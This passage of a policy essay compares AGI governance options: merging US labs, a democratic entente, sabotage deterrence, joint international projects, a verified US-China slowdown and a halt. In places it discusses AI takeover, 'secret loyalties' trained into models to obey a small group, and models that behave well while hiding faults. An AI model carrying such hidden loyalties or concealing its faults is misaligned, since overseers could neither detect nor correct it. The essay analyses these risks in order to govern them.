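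At least part of Greenblatt's 68-point gap is probably causal, because his plans differ so much in the time they allow for safety work, and there is a plausible explanation of how more time lowers risk. If an effort reliably gives researchers another year to study dangerous systems, there is good reason to credit it with some of that gap. There is much less reason to credit an effort that only collects signatures, unless they lead someone to slow development.

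## One project or several

An American president could not bring about Greenblatt's Plan A alone, but might have to decide whether the companies building AGI in the United States should keep competing or merge into one project. Merging them, usually under the government, is called centralisation. It would change who controls the work, how secure it is and how far it is ahead of China. The most thorough comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who updated it in March 2025 and call it a rough research note. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they expect AGI to arrive before any country except China could catch up.

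### Separate companies, strict rules and wide diffusion

The case for competing companies under light rules is that competition produces better methods and spreads the results more widely. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, what research to fund and how to repair a failed training run. A badly run project with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run company, and a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. The companies that signed the White House Accord still work under roughly this arrangement of competition and light rules.

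Under strong rules, the companies would keep competing within limits that a public body sets. For example, Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central body that must approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. The government could also require the leading company to sell its rivals older models, including the weights, which would limit how far ahead it gets. A critic replied that rules this strict amount to centralisation, since one body decides who may train what. One of the authors answered that a regulator who can refuse a training run still doesn't have sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

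The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour spreading AI widely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They doubt that governments can confine such a general technology to a few developers, and think that doing so would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. They would rather make society resilient, for example with better email filters and faster software repairs, so that an attacker with a capable model achieves little. They reject the assumption, common to most of this debate, that whoever builds AGI first will suddenly have decisive power.

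### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and thought no startup could handle it. He also expected the government to be slow to notice and then to act all at once, as it did in the Second World War. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his).

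Aschenbrenner is an unlikely supporter of state control. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as saying he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in industry, and notes that three pages later he calls for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner was reassured by American checks and balances, which he said had held for over 200 years and through earlier technological revolutions.

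Much of the case concerns theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. It cites a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

Later events fit part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. But threatening one company over a contract is a much smaller step than merging it with its competitors. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises about rapid progress and military importance believable but denies that a government takeover follows from them.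 Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government could instead use defence contracts and partnerships with private companies.

Rising costs might also force a merger, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would leave only one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue equally and both make a profit. For example, if each spends 100 billion dollars on training and sales total 250 billion, each would take in 125 billion. This assumes that total sales stay the same, but competition would probably lower prices, so there might be room for fewer developers than this calculation suggests.

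*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps create the dangerous world it describes. The paper draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove several existential threats in the twentieth century because appeals to national security won out over appeals to the safety of humanity. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, like the customers' belief in Merton's example that their bank will fail.

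### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end competition between Western companies, and in the race model more teams usually mean less safety. But Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition can also encourage safety, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers might prefer safer models if they can tell the difference.

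The argument about customers has since weakened. A critic later pointed out to one of the authors that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to these models because they were more capable. The author agreed that this counted against the argument, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. Customers would also have no reason to avoid a model that behaved well in everyday use and hid its faults.

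The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. The further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to hurry, so faster American development could reduce racing. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. The United States could then pause for nearly six months and still finish first. If pooling the companies' computing power brought American AGI forward to 20 months, and China's date stayed the same, the United States could pause for nearly ten. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is particularly useful and AI first threatens human survival.

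China's response could cancel this gain. If the merger prompted China to pool its own computing power and finish in 26 months, the American lead would be six months again, and both countries would reach AGI four months sooner. If China managed its merger better and finished in 24 months, the lead would shrink to four months.

The United States might also gain less than four months, or even lose time. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer lead, the United States might not pause development, because a president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to explain why work should stop.

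One reader considered slower progress the most important effect of centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson had counted slower progress as a disadvantage because it would shorten the lead over China, but it would also give researchers more time to solve alignment. One of the two called the reader's view reasonable, but would rather have competent people working on particular risks than a bureaucracy that slows everything.

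### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson think the main drawback of a merger is that it concentrates power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems. With no rivals to lose customers to, it could charge high prices for older models and keep the newest for its own use. People outside the project would then have much less access to abilities that could change their lives.

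A single project would also be closer to the government. The president can follow one project more closely than five. The government and the project would share resources and become less independent, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or another small group. Suppose a few engineers train a model to obey them in a crisis, and the army later relies on it to guard the capital. If several companies build comparable models, the government can ask one company's experts to examine another's work. With a single project, most people able to find the fault would work for the project that created it. But fierce competition makes it easier for a chief executive to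 justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

Keeping the companies separate does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. If one company uses AI to speed up its own research, it may get so far ahead that the others hardly matter. A merger would then concentrate power little more than keeping the companies separate would.

### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson still think the effect on theft is unclear, because a national project might lead China to try harder, and sooner, to steal the weights. The project might also employ more people than all the companies together, which would mean more people who could leak secrets. In the comments, one of the two writers imagined three companies of 100 employees each becoming a government project of 1,000.

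If merging the projects made the weights harder for anyone to steal but more attractive mainly to China, it would do more to keep them from terrorists and smaller states than from China. This would matter a great deal to someone who fears that AI will help people build weapons of mass destruction, but less to someone who mainly wants to protect the American lead.

Several readers objected that Hadshar and Davidson underrated the security benefits of a single project. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Another gave a hypothetical example in which a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against a single project. Against three, the thief must divide the effort, so the chance against each falls to 33 percent, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 70 percent (1 − 0.67^3). The example assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any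 of the three models is worth as much to the thief as the single project's.

One author replied that several projects could all be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. This author guessed that the government could bring two to five projects to the second-highest level on a five-level scale of AI security, and perhaps to the highest.

Another reader thought the essay should compare projects at equal ability rather than on the same date. A merged project might reach a given ability earlier, so on any one date its models would be more tempting to steal. At equal ability, the temptation should be the same, and the merged project would have better security. The same author answered that the merger itself would convince Chinese leaders that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate, so they would try harder to steal even an equally capable model. Neither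 side offered direct evidence of how Chinese leaders would react, although the whole disagreement depends on it.

### The verdict and the number of gambles

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because of the danger from concentrated power. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of AI takeover much, since China would probably speed up and regulation could reduce much of the racing between Western companies.

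This guess depends partly on how likely they think a takeover is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people who work on the problem. If a merger removed a fifth of that risk, it would lower it by less than two percentage points, which a greater danger of dictatorship could easily outweigh. Someone who starts from a risk of 50 percent would expect the same merger to lower it by ten points.

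The strongest reply in the comments is that more projects mean more risky attempts to build an AGI, even if nobody races. The reader who made this argument believed, on the question raised by *The Polarity Problem*, that one misaligned AGI could be enough to ruin everything because attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill, for example, and an AI might gain control by extorting only a few of them. This reader wanted a single controlled process that inspects each system carefully and uses the aligned ones for safety research before anyone builds another.

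One author replied that one good project might instead save the others. It could find a way to align AGI and share the method, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, which would lead every developer to take more care. The author asked whether it was better to have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, or one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

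The answer depends on whether two aligned AGIs could contain three misaligned ones. The single project fails 60 percent of the time, so five projects are safer only if the two aligned AGIs would contain the other three more than 40 percent of the time. The author thought that for the next few years good projects would do more to save the others than bad ones would to ruin them, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world.

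In the later exchange, this author was more worried about racing than before. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. Most of the debate is about one project versus several, so there is little discussion of merging only some of the companies. A partial merger might reduce the number of gambles while keeping a rival able to expose misconduct.

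### RAND's eight futures

A merger could also affect how much power the United States has after AGI arrives. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes eight possible futures, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains power. Pavel, Ke and colleagues drafted the scenarios after reviewing the literature, then tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers and revised them.

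| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads | American companies and their government dominate ("The New '90s") |
| Its adversaries gain power | China draws level with the United States ("Cold War 2") | China dominates ("Authoritarian Advantage") |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to almost everyone ("The Wild Frontier") | AI systems take control ("The AGI Coup") |
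| Development halts | Countries sign a treaty but partly evade it ("The Corked Bottle") | China takes drastic action, risking war, because it fears falling behind ("Mushroom Cloud Computing") |

Every result appears in both columns, so the degree of centralisation does not determine who gains. Other assumptions matter as much, especially whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding weaknesses in software than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides against making AI widely available. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, AI helps attackers and defenders equally, and widespread use gives people cheap tools against cyberattacks.

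That second assumption is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor hope for. "The Wild Frontier" describes how diffusion could go wrong. In it, AGI is cheap to build, the weights of powerful models leak or are published, and careless developers release poorly tested systems. Governments must then deal with criminals, hostile states and infrastructure failures at the same time. Diffusion therefore looks much better if defences improve as quickly as methods of attack.

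Pavel and colleagues chose the eight futures for the size of their effects, so the selection doesn't indicate how likely each one is. They also warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have missed factors outside the technology. Their notion of centralisation covers the whole world, so if the American companies merged while a Chinese project was close behind, there would still be a race between several actors. They place "The AGI Coup" among the centralised futures even though it begins with a few companies racing each other, so that future is not evidence against merging those companies.

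"Mushroom Cloud Computing" challenges the idea that a longer American lead would make the race calmer. China fears permanent weakness and might threaten Taiwan, much as economic pressure drove Japan to attack Pearl Harbor. A lead long enough to let the United States slow down may also frighten China. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close economic ties with the rest of the world, which might make it more cautious.

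### Whether anyone could undo a merger

Better checks on a single project could change Hadshar and Davidson's verdict. One possibility is to limit the project to safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell the results. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven safety features for a government project, and its priorities include continuously assessing how hard alignment is.

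A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its models only as long as someone forces it to. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson describe the checks imposed on a monopoly as "easier to go back on", and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. They had not seen a plan for such checks that looked nearly strong enough.

Officials might weaken the checks even without planning a coup. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Participants who believed that the first country to act would gain an advantage wanted to bypass normal government processes. An exercise is weak evidence of what real officials would do, but the people running a project founded to beat China would hold the same belief throughout.

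A merger would probably be easier to start than to undo. An administration might begin one under emergency powers, or press the companies until they agreed. A later administration could reverse it by giving copies of the weights to five new companies, but each copy would be another target for thieves, so security officials would have good reason to object. The new companies would also need chips, staff and customers. The people with the power to order a break-up might be those who gained most from the merger, and Pierson's account of politics suggests they would use that power to keep it.

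Fusion research may offer a precedent. One reader of the essay claimed that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century. Another thought that fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics, and that the difficulty of the problem had caused the centralisation. A third estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use 1960s designs other than the tokamak. If so, the older ideas were still available, but private investors took decades to return to them. Nobody can count on having that long to recover from a mistaken merger of AGI projects.

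Separate companies can still merge later, so waiting keeps the option of a single project open. However, waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because nobody can recover model weights that a thief copies in the meantime.

In the formula for early effort, a merger probably has a high *s*, since it would tend to last. But if it is very unclear whether merging is good, *c* is close to one half for anyone pushing for or against it, and the expected gain is small. Hadshar and Davidson therefore prefer work that would help in either case, such as preventing secret loyalties and making strong security cheaper. They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Good versions of both arrangements depend heavily on a competent American government, so if a merger would go well, regulation would often have made it less necessary.

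## Rivalry, deterrence, agreement or halt between states

Whether a merger of the American companies would help depends largely on how China responds, so relations between the two countries may matter more than the number of companies. A coalition of democracies could try to stay ahead of China, or each side could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Several states could build AGI together. The leading states could also agree to go slowly and inspect each other's data centres, or to stop altogether. One arrangement can lead to another, as when a country uses its lead to negotiate an agreement, but the supporters of each disagree about what is most likely to go wrong.

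### A coalition that stays ahead

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form an "entente" to develop powerful AI quickly, secure their supply of chips, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries were better off joining. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

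Much of the plan's appeal is that the coalition would not have to trust China. If a dictatorship built superintelligence first, its subjects might never be able to remove the regime. A coalition with a long lead could also use some of that time to work on safety. Anthropic took a similar position after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, listing the need for democracies to keep the lead among the issues that deserved more urgency.

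The plan works only if the lead lasts, the coalition can control what it builds, and its governments stay democratic while they hold power that nobody outside can check. Amodei published another essay in January 2026. Its central demand, according to The Decoder, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The principle is sensible, but someone would have to enforce it against the most powerful governments in history. An opinion piece in Current Affairs rejects the division into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that Amodei would give this power to an American military that had just invaded another country.

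In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. Tegmark expects people to learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it, so both sides would lose if either built it. He proposes that each country set safety standards that rule out uncontrollable systems, and that countries compete to make useful tools instead. His argument depends on alignment being hard, because a country that could control its AGI would gain from building it first.

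Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid this dependence by accepting the premises of those who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. An American project would then threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which protects it from attack. Rather than wait until they could no longer defend themselves, Chinese leaders might choose a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

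The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China did not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres are too large to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

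The same premises make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could catch up or intervene before anyone gained a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore probably requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves engineers the least time to develop new methods of control. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country.

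This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds all of these premises. It is weaker against someone who wants the coalition to keep a general technological lead without hurrying towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could do this, but Chinese leaders might not be able to distinguish it from a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

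### Threatening sabotage

The fear that rivals will attack an AI project could also help keep relations between states stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

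Rivals could start by spying on the project. They might then tamper with its training so that the finished model performs poorly, and later launch open cyberattacks on its cooling or power supply. They could escalate further to missile strikes on data centres and threats against unrelated targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation, even if they don't recognise it, so no treaty is needed to create it.

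The best argument for deterrence through threats of sabotage is that data centres are much easier to attack than to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. States have also considered preventive attacks before, as when the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even a state that cares nothing for safety would have to slow down if its rivals would otherwise sabotage its work.

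Hendrycks and colleagues consider the alternatives unrealistic. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They also argue that satellites would reveal a secret American project in the desert, and that China would not wait passively for it to succeed.

To maintain deterrence, however, states would need a set of arrangements that would look much like an arms control agreement. Each state would have to know which projects its rivals would attack and how far they would go. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities and an understanding that nobody will fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. States would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists, who are harder to deter. To protect data centres that only run consumer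 services from attack, states could admit inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report whether a site complies and reveal nothing else.

Barnett and Scher point out that rivals have to notice a dangerous project and stop it before it gains a decisive advantage. They may have very little time to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do all the research on their successors and fit a decade of progress into a year. If a rival took three months to discover the loop and decide how to respond, the project would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Projects' security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists out but too weak to keep out a superpower.

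Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage is easy to hide. But sabotage that engineers mistake for a software fault will not deter them. And if a run fails by accident during a crisis, the government may mistake the failure for sabotage and retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AGI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. During the Cold War, each side could risk waiting because enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. A state facing a rival's superintelligence might lose that ability by waiting, so it would have a reason to strike early.

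Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. This seems the most plausible role for the strategy, though a government already planning to attack its rival's data centres may be reluctant to admit inspectors.

### A joint project

Several governments could instead own one project together, so that none of them controlled superintelligence alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its model on Intelsat, which countries founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. The report calls Intelsat a proof of concept for joint projects to build commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat does show that such a project is possible, but nobody expected communications satellites to give their owners the military dominance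 that superintelligence might.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to build its models. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, aiming to get far enough ahead that it could stop at dangerous moments, even for a few months.

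The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and whether to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut them down with kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

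China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this more likely. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused this offer would lose all AI-related trade.

A president would find it harder to become a world dictator under this arrangement than under a purely American project. The arrangement is more likely to be created than a project under the United Nations, but it would be less legitimate. The note's author tentatively prefers it to the other feasible options but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. A reader of the Intelsat report feared that a shared project could not stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might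 justify rejecting the idea.

The kill switches and encrypted weights are meant to guard against the United States seizing the project once it had AGI. They would protect the other members only if American engineers had not found a way around them and if those members' leaders were willing to use them against the strongest country in the world. If China stayed out, a project designed to get decisively ahead might also provoke the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. The project would share this risk with an entente, despite having better internal rules.

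### A slowdown that both sides can check

A deal between the United States and China would address the race directly. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They argue that the many people who assume each side would cheat are wrongly treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

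In their numerical example, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

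The result depends on winning alone having a low value. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give winning alone a low value because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or dictatorship. Supporters of the entente give it a much higher value.

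Even states that want an agreement have to check that the other side is keeping it, and inspections that prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite work that treats this trade-off as the main reason arms control is rare. They expect it to be milder for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres. These are easy to see, and armies need not use them for anything else. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such systems on less hardware or across many small sites.

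The most detailed proposal for such a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors include Greenblatt, who estimated the takeover risk under his own five plans, and Thomas Larsen, who told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the most dangerous stage of development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good choices, but is meant to portray everyone else realistically. It can therefore show whether the plan might work if the United States tried it, but not whether the United States would try it.

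The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. Chinese leaders accept because they share some of the worries and prefer an enforced tie to losing. American leaders have a motive to refuse because a tie is worse for them than winning, which may be why the scenario has to assume that they are wise.

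The two countries first take control of the supply of new chips, which is relatively easy because few factories can make them. Then they trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, which could find an estimated 98.5 percent of them. All these chips go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country install monitoring equipment that should take one or two years to develop. The countries also let each other see all their AI research. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the plan's main mechanism.

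From the early 2030s, the existing companies train better models under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade they pause when AI systems match the best human experts. Engineers, who do not yet rely on these systems having good values, keep them in guarded data centres, have other AI systems watch them, and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them final authority over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. This last step amounts to a deliberate lock-in, and a mistake at that point might be impossible to correct.

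Rapid growth could start a new race even if the deal held. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines much of the growth to economic zones that both countries monitor.

The authors do not want the pause to last indefinitely. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and Alexander mentions that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear treaty expire in 2026. China might also hide the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and use them to train a military AI. Its licensed data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power, and the authors think the hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. But that estimate depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips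 could do as much after four years as all the licensed ones could at the start.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected mainly that, if researchers keep publishing, someone may discover a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and control over large data centres would then be of little use. This reader wanted to restrict publication as well. Another participant replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the authors added that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. A further comment raised the problem that, if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

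Other critics want to go more slowly. The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a longer halt that one reader described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. One author called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. By contrast, Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds some of the authors' expectations too optimistic but thinks the plan would remain viable if AI had much less dramatic economic effects in the medium term.

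### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher of MIRI favor halting frontier AI development, perhaps for decades, before systems become dangerous. They compare this with an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and deterrence by sabotage, and rate each option on four kinds of risk.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
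| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that follow from each scenario's description. A halt that states announced but failed to enforce would belong in a different row.

Barnett and Scher do not think light regulation can last, because governments will want control of AI once it affects the military balance. They reject a national project because too much has to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep its models away from terrorists, overcome technical limits, solve alignment, turn its lead into lasting dominance and prevent anyone from seizing power at home. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of achieving each of these, it would have only a 48 percent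 chance of achieving all seven.

They accept that there isn't enough political support for a halt. For now, they want states to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. States would have to know where the chips are, be able to monitor them, and agree on how to respond to an emergency. A government that thinks the danger of a takeover is exaggerated could still want these powers for use against terrorists. Building an off switch would not commit anyone to using it, so this part of the proposal keeps the most options open.

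The argument for a halt is that, if alignment is very hard, staying ahead would only determine which country caused the disaster, and a ten-year slowdown might end before anyone had solved the problem. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to decide how to resume development. A halt would also delay any cures and economic growth that AI might bring.

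MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit dangerous research and the scale of training, while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. The limits on research would answer the objection about efficient algorithms, but they would be much harder to enforce than the limits on training, because inspectors can count chips in a building, but a new idea may be known to only a few people.

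A halt also needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that shared fear of such a conflict would be enough. If it were not, enforcing the halt would carry much the same danger of escalation as deterrence by sabotage. An off switch that works everywhere could also help a tyrant, so Barnett and Scher want several countries to control it. Their rating for harmful lock-in, the only one of their four risk ratings that is not low, reflects some of this danger.

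### What China and other states have asked for

Most of these proposals come from Americans or Britons and assign China a role, but China's own documents emphasise different things. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a position that would rule out the entente and probably the Intelsat model. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

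The action plan has 13 points, many of them about spreading the technology through shared infrastructure, open-source models and training for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, a widely accepted governance framework and the exchange of information about threats. It treats the United Nations as the main channel for cooperation. It does not propose limiting the size of training runs or pausing before superintelligence.

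China's stated position is compatible with some kind of agreement, but it is little evidence that Chinese leaders would accept foreign inspectors in their data centres. Official documents are also weak evidence of what a government would agree to in private. China has less access to advanced chips than the United States, so it gains from rules against exclusion whatever its leaders think about the danger of AI.

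States that are not leading developers have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in the rules. A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. That year, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the African Union endorsed a strategy centred on development. To a government whose hospitals have no AI tools, a halt led by the United States and China may look like a way for those two countries to keep their advantage permanently.

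The proposals offer these countries little power. Forethought admits that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the group as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international check on AGI. In Alexander's account of Plan A, other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth, but have no real vote.

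A few countries could demand more. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Forethought suggests that countries essential to the supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, or to supply China instead. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Forethought concedes that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is near and that they may lose all power over their future.

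### What decides the ranking

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic enough to consider a Chinese victory about as bad as an American one. Amodei's plan makes sense only if the winner has a good chance of controlling what it builds. Someone who shares his confidence would see a halt as a harmful delay.

People also disagree about whether states can verify compliance. Plan A says inspectors could find nearly all the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a treaty without verification and the threat of force, so they begin with threats. Efficient algorithms would make projects harder to find, which would make every agreement harder to check and sabotage harder to carry out.

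A country with a short lead in AGI development needs its rival's agreement before it can pause. The longer its lead, the more it gives up by accepting a tie.

People differ on how bad a rival's victory would be. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, even though it knows it is risking human extinction.

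An invented example shows how one changed answer can reverse a ranking. In it, an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 points and a rival's victory as a loss of 50. If a coalition races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. If it agrees to a slowdown, there is a 30 percent chance that the rival cheats, hurries and wins. If alignment is hard, a hurried AGI leads to a takeover 40 percent of the time and a slowly built one 10 percent of the time.

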